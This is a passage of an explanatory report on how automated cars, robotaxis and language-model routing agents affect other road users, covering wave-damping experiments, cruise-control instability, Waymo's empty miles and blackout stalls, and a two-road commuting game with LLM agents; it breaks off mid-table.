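The second network is a simplified Amsterdam metro, where 100 commuters from the west and 100 from the east travel to the central station. Costs are travel times that increase with crowding. At equilibrium, each new line helps:

| Network | Total cost | Extra cost per commuter from the west |
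|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line opened in 2018 | 9,700 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.8 |
| With a possible future link from the west to Amstel station | 6,648 | 4.5 |

The price of anarchy is 1 in all three networks, so selfish choices do not conflict with the best total, but unequal learning speeds still cause problems. With the North–South line, the total eventually reaches its best value, but can take thousands of steps to do so when one group learns five times as fast as the other. If the eastern commuters learn faster, the western commuters end up with longer trips than they would have at equilibrium. With the future link, some combinations of learning speeds never reach the best total.

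Slower learners do not necessarily lose from a new line. Opening the North–South line halves the equilibrium gap between west and east, so western commuters could benefit less than predicted and still be better off than before. The simulations group people by where they live, on the grounds that wealthier people tend to explore more. They include no automated cars, but a fleet that pooled data from all its trips would probably learn faster than individual drivers, making those drivers the slow group. For people who adapt slowly, Michailidis and colleagues suggest targeted communication, live travel information and opening new lines in phases.

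## Automated driving in the same lane as people

Automated cars can also affect people whose routes never change. A car that brakes late or leaves a long gap alters the trips of the drivers behind it. Researchers have tested this with real cars on tracks and highways, so the evidence depends less on simulation than the evidence on routing does.

### How a stop-and-go wave grows

Suppose one driver in a dense line of cars slows slightly. The driver behind notices a moment later, when the gap has already shrunk, and brakes a little harder to restore it. Each driver after that brakes harder still, until someone far back stops. Cars at the front of this small jam then drive away while others join at the rear, so the jam moves backwards along the road. Traffic researchers call this a stop-and-go wave, and it can start without a crash, hill or junction.

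If each driver enlarges a slowdown by 5 percent, a drop of 1 km/h becomes 2.7 km/h after 20 cars and 19 km/h after 60. A line of cars is string stable if small speed changes do not grow in this way. Bahavarnia and Taha (2024), in *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?*, use a general condition for string stability that is easy to apply to a car with this rule:

acceleration = k · (gap − desired gap) + c · (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

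The desired gap is a fixed distance plus T seconds of travel at the car's own speed. A line of such cars is string stable if 2cT + kT² is at least 2, so longer gaps and stronger reactions both help, as long as the car reacts without delay.

One steady car can make up for several unsteady ones, because their effects on a slowdown multiply. To offset 20 drivers who each enlarge a slowdown by 5 percent, a car has to shrink it to 38 percent of its size. In theory, a single automated car with strong enough reactions could steady any number of human drivers, but Bahavarnia and Taha show that this isn't true when those reactions have realistic limits.

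### One steady car on a ring road

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around. They copied the design from Sugiyama and colleagues, who first showed that waves arise on such a ring without any outside cause. Standard driving models produce the same result, as Piccoli (2023) illustrates with a simulation of 22 cars in *Control of multi-agent systems*.

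The researchers asked the drivers to imagine rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened. That instruction kept people from smoothing the traffic on their own, but it may also have made the waves stronger than usual. Waves appeared within three minutes in every run. After at least 45 seconds of stop-and-go traffic, the researchers changed how one car drove:

- In run A, a computer held a speed that an outside observer had chosen, and slowed only if the car ahead got too close. At equal speeds it began to slow at a gap of 6 metres. If it was closing in at 3 metres per second, it began at 15 metres.
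- In run B, a trained driver did much the same by watching the speedometer.
- In run C, the computer averaged the car's own speed over the past 38 seconds, about one lap, and aimed for that average. It went up to 1 metre per second faster when the gap was long.

All three methods use the gap as a buffer. The car ahead speeds up and brakes, so the gap grows and shrinks, while the controlled car covers the same distance at a nearly constant speed. The table compares traffic with waves to the best period of control in each run:

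| Run | Fuel, litres per 100 km | Hard braking, events per car per km | Flow, cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: computer, 21 cars | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B: trained driver, 21 cars | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C: computer without outside help, 22 cars | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The controlled car's speed matters. In run A, the wave almost vanished when the car drove at 7.5 metres per second. At 8 metres per second, the car was faster than the traffic, so it kept catching up and braking, and a wave returned.

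The fuel savings are convincing because fuel use in run B went back to its old level as soon as the driver stopped smoothing. The gains in flow are less certain. Flow in run A was highest, at 2,133 cars an hour, after the researchers had switched the controller off, so people may just have been driving faster by then. In run C, flow was 2,160 cars an hour before the first strong wave, and the controller never brought it back to that level.

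Nobody could overtake on the ring, so the controlled car lost no more time than the others. The 2.5 percent slowdown in run C affected every car.

Run B also shows that drivers can smooth traffic without automation. In *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025), drivers on a closed circuit kept longer gaps after a course in smooth driving. Their estimated fuel use fell, and their average speed did not change significantly.

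### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, several of the same researchers tested the idea on a public highway, Interstate 24 near Nashville. Their group, CIRCLES, included four universities and worked with Nissan and Tennessee's transport department. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* describes a five-day test of 100 cars with modified cruise control. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, a team member's account, explains that a central server calculated target speeds for the cars from their own readings and commercial traffic data. The test produced 3,800 hours of driving data, Temple University (2023) reported, and about 300 cameras tracked every vehicle along four miles of the road.

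Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, analysed what happened around one of the 100 cars as it met a wave in the third of four lanes. Its driver steered while the controller set its speed. At each moment the controller calculated three accelerations and applied the lowest:

1. The highest acceleration that would still let the car avoid a crash if the car ahead braked as hard as it could.
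2. The acceleration that would bring the car towards its target speed.
3. An acceleration that anticipated the next move of the car ahead, so that the controlled car could respond early and gently.

The variance of speed was 52 percent lower among the cars up to 400 metres behind the controlled car than among the cars ahead of it (9.4 versus 19.6 m²/s²). The typical deviation from the average speed fell from 4.4 to 3.1 metres per second. For part of the wave, the controlled car held a steady speed while the cars ahead stopped and started. In a lane without an automated car, the wave continued through the whole stretch.

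The effect faded with distance. Compared with traffic ahead of the car, variance was 52 percent lower over the first 600 metres behind it, 22 percent lower over the first 1,000 and 5 percent higher over the first 1,400. If each car in dense traffic takes up about 25 metres, 600 metres of lane holds 24 cars, so keeping a whole lane smooth would take about one controlled car in 24, or 4 percent of traffic. Hayat and colleagues had expected controlled cars to make up 1 to 3 percent of traffic during the test. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the research group's own summary, puts the share that can smooth waves at about 5 percent.

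This is good evidence that one car can calm the traffic just behind it, but it comes from a single car and a single wave. Nobody can know how that wave would have developed in the same lane without the car, and the comparison with another lane is only a partial substitute.

### Measured speeds and modelled fuel

Hayat and colleagues expected smoother traffic to save fuel, but they used the cameras to measure speeds and did not measure fuel use. CIRCLES aimed to improve the energy efficiency of highway traffic by at least 10 percent, and it relies on models that calculate fuel use from speed, acceleration and slope. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) tested such models against a Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car can drive without moving. Such a test can show whether a model calculates fuel use correctly, but not how much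 the 100 cars smoothed the traffic.

A large drop in speed variation can save little fuel. *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025) simulated a line of ten cars in which a new controller reduced oscillations by up to 46.78 percent but fuel use by at most 2.74 percent. The savings measured on the ring were far larger, at 22 to 43 percent, perhaps because traffic there was much rougher to begin with. For a real highway, a saving of a few percent seems a safer guess.

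### Who pays for smoother traffic

On a highway, other drivers can move into the gap in front of a smoothing car. Stern and colleagues warned that large gaps may trigger lane changes, which can start new waves. On Interstate 24, a close cut-in could switch the controller off. The driver then had to rebuild the gap by hand before switching the controller back on.

When a lane carries 1,800 cars an hour, the cars pass two seconds apart, so a car that merges in front of the smoothing car and stays there delays it, and everyone behind it, by about two seconds. Ten such cars would delay them by about 20 seconds. The drivers who cut in presumably gain time, and the cars behind them in their old lane move up by one place.

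The smoothing car's user gets a steadier ride in return, and so do perhaps 20 drivers behind, who probably also save some fuel. Most of the benefit is a positive externality, so a buyer who thinks only of her own trip has little reason to pay for smoothing. Hayat and colleagues reported neither travel times nor the number of cut-ins, so we can't tell from their results whether the smoothing car arrived later than it would have otherwise.

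### Cruise control that makes waves grow

Commercial adaptive cruise control keeps a set time gap to the car ahead. It serves the person in the car, and its makers need not consider the twentieth car behind. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow*, summarise earlier tests on roads and tracks, many of which found that it enlarged speed changes:

- Knoop and colleagues (2019) drove seven such cars in a row on a public freeway and concluded that lines of more than three or four were unsuitable.
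- He and colleagues (2020) put three of them between two human-driven cars on a freeway. The three used 2.7 to 20.5 percent more energy than cars did when humans drove all five.
- Gunter and colleagues (2021) tested seven behind a lead car that slowed down, and found the commercial systems string unstable.
- Ciuffo and colleagues (2021) tested ten behind a lead car. These were unstable too, but the researchers traced the problem to the manufacturers' algorithms and not to automation as such.

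In three-car tests by Shi and Li (2021), however, automated cars always used less fuel than human drivers under the same settings. As in the stability tests described above, longer gaps made the cars steadier but could reduce the road's capacity below its level with human drivers.

The choice of gap therefore puts the user's interests in conflict with those of the people behind. A driver who picks the shortest setting to discourage other cars from cutting in may keep her place in the lane, while the cars behind her go through larger changes in speed.

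Zheng and colleagues measured this trade-off in an experiment in October 2021. They spaced six automated cars evenly through lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 cars on a straight test track, behind a lead car that held 20 or 30 km/h. The automated cars kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds. For comparison, the researchers also tested the three longer lines with people driving every car.

| Cars in line | Automated share | Growth of speed swings, compared with all-human line | Length of line, compared with all-human line |
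|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | Much slower | 27–30% longer |
| 13 | 50% | No significant difference | 25–30% longer |
| 20 | 32% | No significant difference | 15–20% longer |

At the same speed, a line that is 30 percent longer carries about 23 percent fewer cars an hour. Drivers in the ten-car line got steadier traffic in exchange for the lost capacity, but drivers in the two longest lines did not.

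On the ring, by contrast, one car in 21 was enough, probably because the controllers were designed for different purposes. The ring controllers deliberately ignored short-term speed changes by the car ahead, whereas the cars on the straight track responded to every change to keep a fixed time gap.

The stability condition supports the same conclusion. The automated cars had k and c both set to 0.3, so with T = 1.5, 2cT + kT² = 1.58. That is less than 2, so speed changes should grow, and they did grow very slightly even in the seven-car line, where every car behind the leader was automated. Raising c to 1 brings the sum to 3.68. When Zheng and colleagues simulated that change, the 20-car line became steadier and 2 percent shorter. Carmakers can therefore tune automated cars to improve stability without taking up more road.

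### Automatic steering and turn-taking

Drivers also share roads through courtesy. On a street too narrow for two cars to pass, one driver waits today and may expect the same favour tomorrow. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested how automated help affects such exchanges.

Three hundred people recruited online played in pairs for ten rounds. Each person used an onboard camera to drive a small robot car along a real miniature road while their partner drove towards them on the same road. A player could earn up to $1.50 a round, but the payment shrank as the trip took longer and fell to nothing after 30 seconds. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75 percent.

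Economists call this a game of chicken. An unobstructed trip has a payoff of b, and giving way reduces that payoff by c. If one driver goes straight and the other gives way, the first gets b and the second gets b − c. If both go straight, they crash and get nothing. A pair does best by taking turns, which gives each driver an average of b − c/2 per round.

Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once when another came close. Others had automatic steering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment. Some had both. The two partners always had the same equipment and knew it. In half the pairs, the partners could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

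| Automated help | One driver gave way (no messages) | Took turns (no messages) | Took turns (with messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% of rounds | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave people time to work out who should go first but left the decision to them, and it became more common for one of them to give way. Automatic steering removed the danger of a head-on crash, which had been the reason to give way. Players sped up, and in at least 96 percent of cases they had not swerved by the time the warning came. At that speed, drivers who gave way often did so too late for the other driver to benefit. People also sent fewer messages, and many of those arrived after the cars had passed each other.

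Despite the loss of turn-taking, players with automatic steering earned more than those in any other group, including the pairs who had learned to take turns. They reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner than players without help and earned 12.5 cents more a round. If an automatic swerve costs c*, two drivers who both go straight earn b − c* each, which is more than they would earn by taking turns whenever c* is less than half of c.

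Shirado and colleagues treat the manual drivers' lower earnings as a trade-off for the chance to reciprocate. But the researchers assigned the equipment at random, so nobody chose that trade-off. The players with automatic steering may have lost goodwill, since people were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them.

Automatic braking and steering together did more harm. The car first stopped, then crept off the road, so relying on it left people worse off than giving way early. Taking turns would have worked best, but pairs who could exchange messages took turns in only 5.3 percent of rounds, compared with 24.7 percent for pairs without any help. People kept driving straight because they knew they couldn't crash head-on, and both partners arrived later than manual drivers did.

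In a follow-up with 60 of the participants, some pairs lost their automatic steering after five rounds and did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five. Shirado and colleagues see this as a sign that the technology can weaken a social norm even after it is gone. That may be right, but 15 pairs and five rounds are too few to show that the effect lasts.

Both drivers in every pair in the experiment had equal protection, so the results can't show who would be worse off if only one driver were protected. The payoffs suggest that it might be the protected driver, because someone who knows that the oncoming car will always swerve can go straight every time.

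### Cars that cooperate without meaning to

Cars can also end up cooperating when each is rewarded only for its own speed. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, simulated a three-lane ring road one kilometre long on which automated cars learned when to change lanes. Each car's reward was its own speed minus a penalty for each lane change, with no term for other vehicles.

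Cooperation could benefit both groups because automated cars followed each other more closely than they followed human-driven cars. An automated car kept a minimum gap of 1 second behind another automated car and 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven one. Human drivers kept 1.5 seconds behind either. If half the cars are automated and the order is random, the average gap is 1.31 seconds. If the two types travel in separate groups, the average falls to 1.25 seconds. Sorting therefore frees about 5 percent of the road, and both groups can use that space to go faster.

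Chen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of traffic density and automated share. The highest traffic flow was greater than under the simulator's standard lane-changing rules. They concluded that both groups gained or at least did not lose, but they counted a group as no worse off if its average speed fell by up to 4 percent. That tolerance is generous, since sorting frees only about 5 percent of the road in an even mix. Human drivers' average speed fell by at most 1 percent, so any larger losses fell on the automated cars.

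The researchers fitted a bargaining model to the simulated speeds and estimated that human drivers received 65 percent of the freed space and automated cars 35 percent, so the larger share went to people who had not bought an automated car. The simulated cars had no passengers, and their reward counted only speed and lane changes. The split therefore can't be explained by the researchers' suggestion that passengers of automated cars may push less for speed because they already enjoy other benefits, such as free time.

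The "self-interested" cars were not fully independent. Chen and colleagues assumed that one company owned them all, and every car used the same neural network, which learned from the whole fleet's experience. Cars from competing companies might not learn matching behavior. *Emergence of Collective Rationality in Mixed Autonomous Driving Systems*, which reports similar simulations, calls its finding "initial evidence". The gain also depends on automated cars following one another more closely than they follow human drivers. Chen and colleagues assumed this because they lacked data on real automated cars.

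## Robotaxis on city streets

Robotaxis are driverless cars that people hail with an app, and cities can now see what a fleet of them does without a simulation. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, leads the US market. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 14 cities by September 2026, and the company told CNN (2026) that it completes more than half a million rides a week.

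Robotaxis can delay other people by taking up street space. This happens in normal operation, when a car drives empty to its next passenger or waits at the kerb for one, and also when something goes wrong, such as a car stalling in front of an ambulance. Better engineering should reduce breakdowns, but it could increase empty driving by making the service more popular.

### Miles without a passenger

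Smith (June 2026) reported in *Why, Robot* that driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as normal taxis do. The story drew on Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026), which measured miles instead of time and compared robotaxis with ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft.

Waymo has to send the California Public Utilities Commission monthly mileage totals for three kinds of driving: waiting or repositioning, driving to a passenger who has booked, and carrying a passenger. Abdelhalim counted the first two as empty. From August 2023 to December 2025, Waymo's cars made 13.8 million trips in California and drove 86.3 million miles, of which 40 million, or 46.4 percent, were empty. Abdelhalim cites a 2019 estimate that more than 40 percent of ride-hailing miles are empty, so the two services look similar on this measure.

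The passenger share rose from 36 percent in the first month to 55–57 percent in mid-2025, then stopped improving. As the fleet grew, cars drove less distance to each pickup, and by the end of 2025 they waited about 18 minutes between trips, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period. But the share of miles spent waiting or repositioning showed no clear trend. Abdelhalim told Smith that robotaxis have to spread out across the city from a depot, whereas human drivers start from their homes. The cars also have to go back to charge. Waymo's San Francisco service has relied mostly on one depot in the southeast of its area, according to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026).

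How much traffic a robotaxi trip adds depends on what the passenger would have done otherwise. Over the whole period, the average trip had 3.4 miles with a passenger and 2.9 without:

| Without the robotaxi, the passenger would have | Car miles then | Car miles with the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Walked or taken a bus | 0 | 6.3 |
| Driven her own car | 3.4, plus any search for parking | 6.3 |
| Hailed a human driver (40% of miles empty) | 5.6 | 6.3 |

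Even if every robotaxi trip replaced a private one, total driving would rise unless drivers had been circling for almost 3 miles to find parking. The city would gain parking space, though, because a private car stays parked for hours after its trip.

There is little evidence on how robotaxi passengers would otherwise have travelled. In a survey that Waymo (2024) described to San Francisco's transport authority, 36 percent of its riders in the city had used the service to connect to public transport. Some robotaxi trips are therefore combined with train or bus trips, but this figure doesn't measure how many replaced a private car trip.

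### Waymo's answer and the kerb

Fleisher (2026), who manages policy research at Waymo, accepts in *Waymo Speaks* that roughly 40 percent of ride-hailing miles are empty and that this generally holds for driverless fleets. She was replying to a report that applied California's figures to New York, and she argues that cars in a denser city would drive less to reach the next passenger. The decline in pickup driving in California fits her argument, but the miles spent waiting and repositioning did not fall in the same way.

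Her main argument is that Waymo has an incentive to reduce empty miles because it pays for the energy, wear and risk of "every single empty mile driven", whereas Uber's drivers pay for their own. This is a good reason to expect some improvement. But Waymo doesn't pay for the delay that an empty car causes to the cars behind it, which is the same part of the marginal cost that drivers in Pigou's example ignored. It will therefore stop cutting empty miles once further cuts no longer save it money, even if they would still save other people time.

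Fleisher proposes letting the cars park between rides. At Waymo's request, researchers from two University of California campuses modelled this and found that waiting at the kerb cut empty miles by more than 60 percent. The average California trip at the end of 2025 had about 2.8 empty miles and 3.6 with a passenger, so a 60 percent cut would lower the empty share from 44 percent to about 24 percent. That would be a large gain for traffic if a real fleet could match the model.

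It would also move the cost to another commons, because a waiting robotaxi takes a space that a delivery van, a bus or a resident could use. Fleisher writes that Waymo prefers off-street lots and keeps to one waiting car per side of a block. She also cites the researchers' estimate that a kerb space for robotaxis could bring local shops eight to ten times as many potential customer visits as one for parking private cars. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on which use the robotaxis displace.

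Electrek (2026), citing city records, reported that Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totalling $957,008. They received 589 in all of 2024. The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was parking in spots reserved for buses and other specific vehicles. The fines, which average about $115, go to the city, and the people whose way the cars blocked receive none of the money.

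### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at intersections and stayed there.

The most detailed official account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with state regulators. Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars were in the outage area that day and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. The car eventually drove on in 96 percent of cases, which leaves as many as 64 cases in which someone had to retrieve it. The county transport authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops rather than cars.

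When a Waymo car can't determine what to do, it can request advice from a human assistant. CNN reported in June 2026 that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, or one for every 57 cars in a fleet of 4,000. That may be enough when cars need help at different times. In the blackout, hundreds of cars running the same software met the same problem at once, and Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests had slowed its responses. While the cars waited for help, people behind them had to wait too.

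Fire department records describe three cases in which this affected an emergency:

- At the substation fire itself, firefighters had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic so that more crews could get through.
- A stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to another fire. A dispatcher who had called the company for help was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first warned operators to avoid the area.

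Waymos also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, and delayed one for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. They received about 40 percent more emergency calls than usual that day. City staff therefore handled much of the response, and people who had not hailed a robotaxi waited the longest.

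SFMTA counted 42 separate reports involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. The outage would have slowed traffic even without the cars, and the agency says its records can't cleanly separate the two effects. It also believes it undercounted the incidents, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and agreed that cities rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled robotaxis. It declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic.

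### Incidents in 2026

Four months after the hearing, dozens of Waymos got stuck in San Francisco again, this time in a traffic jam after the July 4 fireworks, and they made the jam worse. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

CNN used emergency calls, police reports and records of city council meetings to identify hundreds of incidents in several cities. In Phoenix, a Waymo drove onto light rail tracks with a passenger inside, and rail workers had to respond. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises CNN's written report, in which Austin officials said that Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March. The company had also asked emergency services to check on passengers who wouldn't get out, some of whom were drunk and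 asleep. Waymo said it had since cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

Waymo says these incidents are a tiny fraction of its rides, and the numbers support this. At half a million rides a week, even 1,000 incidents a year would be one for every 26,000 rides. But nobody can calculate the true rate from CNN's cases, because CNN gathered them from whatever records it could find and companies don't have to track near misses fully. The rate per ride also leaves out how many people each incident delayed.

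*Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a July 2026 announcement from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, reports a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. In its letter to developers, which it published in full, the agency rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare special cases.

Waymo's cars have also had trouble on freeways. The company recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars after some drove into construction zones, and records show seven such cases in the Bay Area in a single day (ABC7 News, *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*). On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed work area on Highway 101, and that another had tried to pass police officers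 who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, for the second time that year (Planetizen, *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?*, 2026). Trips that would have used a freeway now use ordinary streets, where an extra car may well delay more people.

### Fewer crashes

The strongest argument for robotaxis is that they crash less. Waymo (2026) compared its record over more than 220 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82 percent fewer with any reported injury, whoever was at fault.

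The empty miles offset only a small part of the safety benefit, though David Zipper, a transport writer whom Smith interviewed, said they "seem to counteract" the safety claims. If the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is per mile driven, and every passenger mile takes 1.87 miles of driving, robotaxis still have about 66 percent fewer injury crashes per passenger mile than a private car with no empty miles. Fewer crashes should also mean fewer traffic jams, which would offset some of the delay that empty cars cause other drivers.

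The combined effect of the two is unknown. Abdelhalim counted miles, SFMTA counted stops and reports, and CNN collected incidents, but none of them measured how much longer or shorter other drivers' trips became. Measuring this would require a record of where the robotaxis were and travel times on the same streets before and after the fleet arrived, ideally compared with similar streets without robotaxis. *How many Waymos is too many Waymos?*, a March 2026 newspaper column, complains that Waymo won't disclose how many cars it has on San Francisco's streets and that no rule requires it to.

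The Frisc recounts that city officials had already tried in vain for years to get data from Uber and Lyft. When the county transport authority published a report in 2023 on how ride-hailing clogged the city's streets, it still had to rely on incomplete and heavily redacted records.

### Rules and fees for robotaxis

NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026) explains that state law bars many US cities from regulating robotaxis. In California, most of the rules in force come from the state. Newmobility.news reports that since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer of a car that breaks traffic law. A year earlier, officers who watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn could only let it go. Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site, reports that operators have also had to answer calls from emergency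 crews within 30 seconds since the same date.

Proposals elsewhere go further. A bill in Washington, D.C., would tax operators 15 cents a mile to deter empty cars from circling (Axios, *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*, 2026). It would also limit each company to 200 cars at first and charge it $6 million for a three-year permit (Sidley, *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*). In Portland, Oregon, councillors debated fleet caps before Waymo had launched there (Pickar, *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*, 2026). In a letter to the state, San Francisco's mayor called for operators to prove that they can handle a major emergency before they expand (Alvarez, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules*, 2026).

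| Measure | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports of trips and miles | California | In force, with heavy redactions |
| Parking fines | San Francisco | In force |
| Police notices to manufacturers | California | In force since July 2026 |
| Freeway ban for Waymo | California | In force since November 11, 2026 |
| Duty to report near misses | Arizona | Bill failed in 2026 |
| Penalties for blocking traffic or emergency crews | California | Los Angeles officials supported a bill in June 2026 |
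| Proof of emergency readiness before expansion | California | San Francisco's mayor requested it in July 2026 |
| Fleet cap | Washington, D.C., and Portland | Under discussion in July 2026 |
| Tax per mile | Washington, D.C. | Under discussion in July 2026 |

Capping the number of robotaxis may do little for traffic. A small fleet has to drive further to each pickup, and people who can't get a robotaxi may hail a human driver whose car also runs empty for much of the day. The permit fee in the D.C. bill would come to $10,000 per car per year for a fleet of 200. The fee doesn't depend on mileage, so it gives an operator no reason to avoid empty driving.

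A tax of 15 cents per mile would come to about 96 cents on the average California trip at the end of 2025, of which 42 cents would be for empty miles. Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* supports a mileage fee on the separate ground that electric fleets pay no fuel tax towards the roads they use so heavily. But the rate would be the same at 3 a.m. as at rush hour, when an empty car delays far more people, so a congestion charge could match the harm more closely. The tax would also make waiting at the kerb cheaper relative to circling, so a city would need to decide where the cars may wait before adopting it.

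## Language-model agents and people sharing two roads

The automated cars in the earlier cases ran software built for driving or routing. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also choose a route by reading the traffic news and naming a road. If many commuters rely on the same model, their agents may all react to the news in the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested how much delay this causes, and who suffers it, when people share the roads with these agents.

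### A game with two identical roads

Every morning, a group of commuters choose between two identical roads. A road that a share p of them uses takes 20 + 80p minutes, which is about 20 minutes when it is nearly empty, 60 when it carries half the group and 100 when it carries everyone. The other road carries the remaining 1 − p, so the average trip takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80[p² + (1 − p)²]

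minutes. Because p² + (1 − p)² equals ½ + 2(p − ½)², this simplifies to

60 + 160(p − ½)²

The average travel time is lowest, at 60 minutes, when the group splits evenly between the two roads. That split is also the only user equilibrium, since anyone on a busier road could save time by switching. The price of anarchy is therefore 1, meaning that drivers who succeed in minimizing their own travel time also minimize the group's total. In Pigou's and Braess's networks, by contrast, the group loses time even though no driver makes a mistake.

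Commuters don't need to coordinate to do well in this game. If each of 50 commuters tossed a coin every morning to choose a road, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes.

### What one sentence changed

In the main experiment, all 50 commuters were agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent received the rules, its own routes and travel times from the past five days, and a daily traffic message. The researchers also prompted each agent to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. They assigned roads at random on day 1, and the agents chose their own roads from day 2 to day 60.

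Ezaki and colleagues compared four messages, with ten runs of each. The averages leave out the first five days:

| Daily message | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before | Agents changing roads each day | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 66% | 71 min |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 71% | 64 min |
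| The same tip and a warning | 4% | 7% | 95 min |

Without a message, the agents reacted to their own last trip, and nearly all reacted the same way. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road on day 2. All 29 left it the next morning while 19 of the other 21 stayed on the faster road, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. The jam then moved back and forth between the roads. With the tip, the result came close to the ideal because about half of the agents followed it.

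The warning was a single sentence. It told the agents that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch to the recommended road, which might then become congested. That one sentence raised the average trip from 64 minutes to 95, through a loop that repeated every day:

1. The tip names the emptier road.
2. Each agent expects the others to go there, so it stays away.
3. Hardly anyone goes, the road stays empty, and the next day's tip names it again.

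In one run, the agents mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding one in 89 percent of the reasons they gave for their choices. These reasons fit the behaviour well, although a model's stated reasons don't prove how it made a choice.

The result is not an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would take 26.4 minutes, saving almost 69. Its switch would also help the group, because the 46 agents left behind would each save 1.6 minutes, while the 3 already on the other road would each lose 1.6. On Pigou's narrow road, by contrast, nobody could gain by leaving.

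The agents did not correct the mistake with experience. Ezaki and colleagues extended the ten runs to day 100, and the crowding continued in all of them. Most agents had only slow trips in their five-day history and no recent experience of the other road. In runs with 20 agents, even the few that tried the other road and had a fast trip nearly always returned to the crowded one the next day.

Showing the agents the previous day's travel times as evidence, along with the tip and warning, helped only a little. The average trip fell from 95 minutes to 86, and still only 13 percent of agents took the recommended road.

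Changing the message affected the agents' choices faster than experience did. On day 31 of some new runs, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with travel times alone. At least 96 percent of agents then chose the empty road and jammed it, so traffic was no better at first. The swings then shrank, and trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes between days 36 and 50. When the researchers made the opposite change, no agent took the recommended road on day 31.

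### Other models and reasoning settings

Some models can work through a problem before they answer, a setting known as reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini had it switched off in the main experiment. Ezaki and colleagues later tried it with reasoning on, and also tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, and models from Anthropic and Google. They called a run frozen if most agents stayed on the same road for at least ten days in a row, the split was very uneven and few agents switched. The table gives averages over five runs:

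| Model | Trip with the tip | Trip with the tip and warning | Frozen runs with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 min | 94 min | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 min | 70 min | 0 of 5 |
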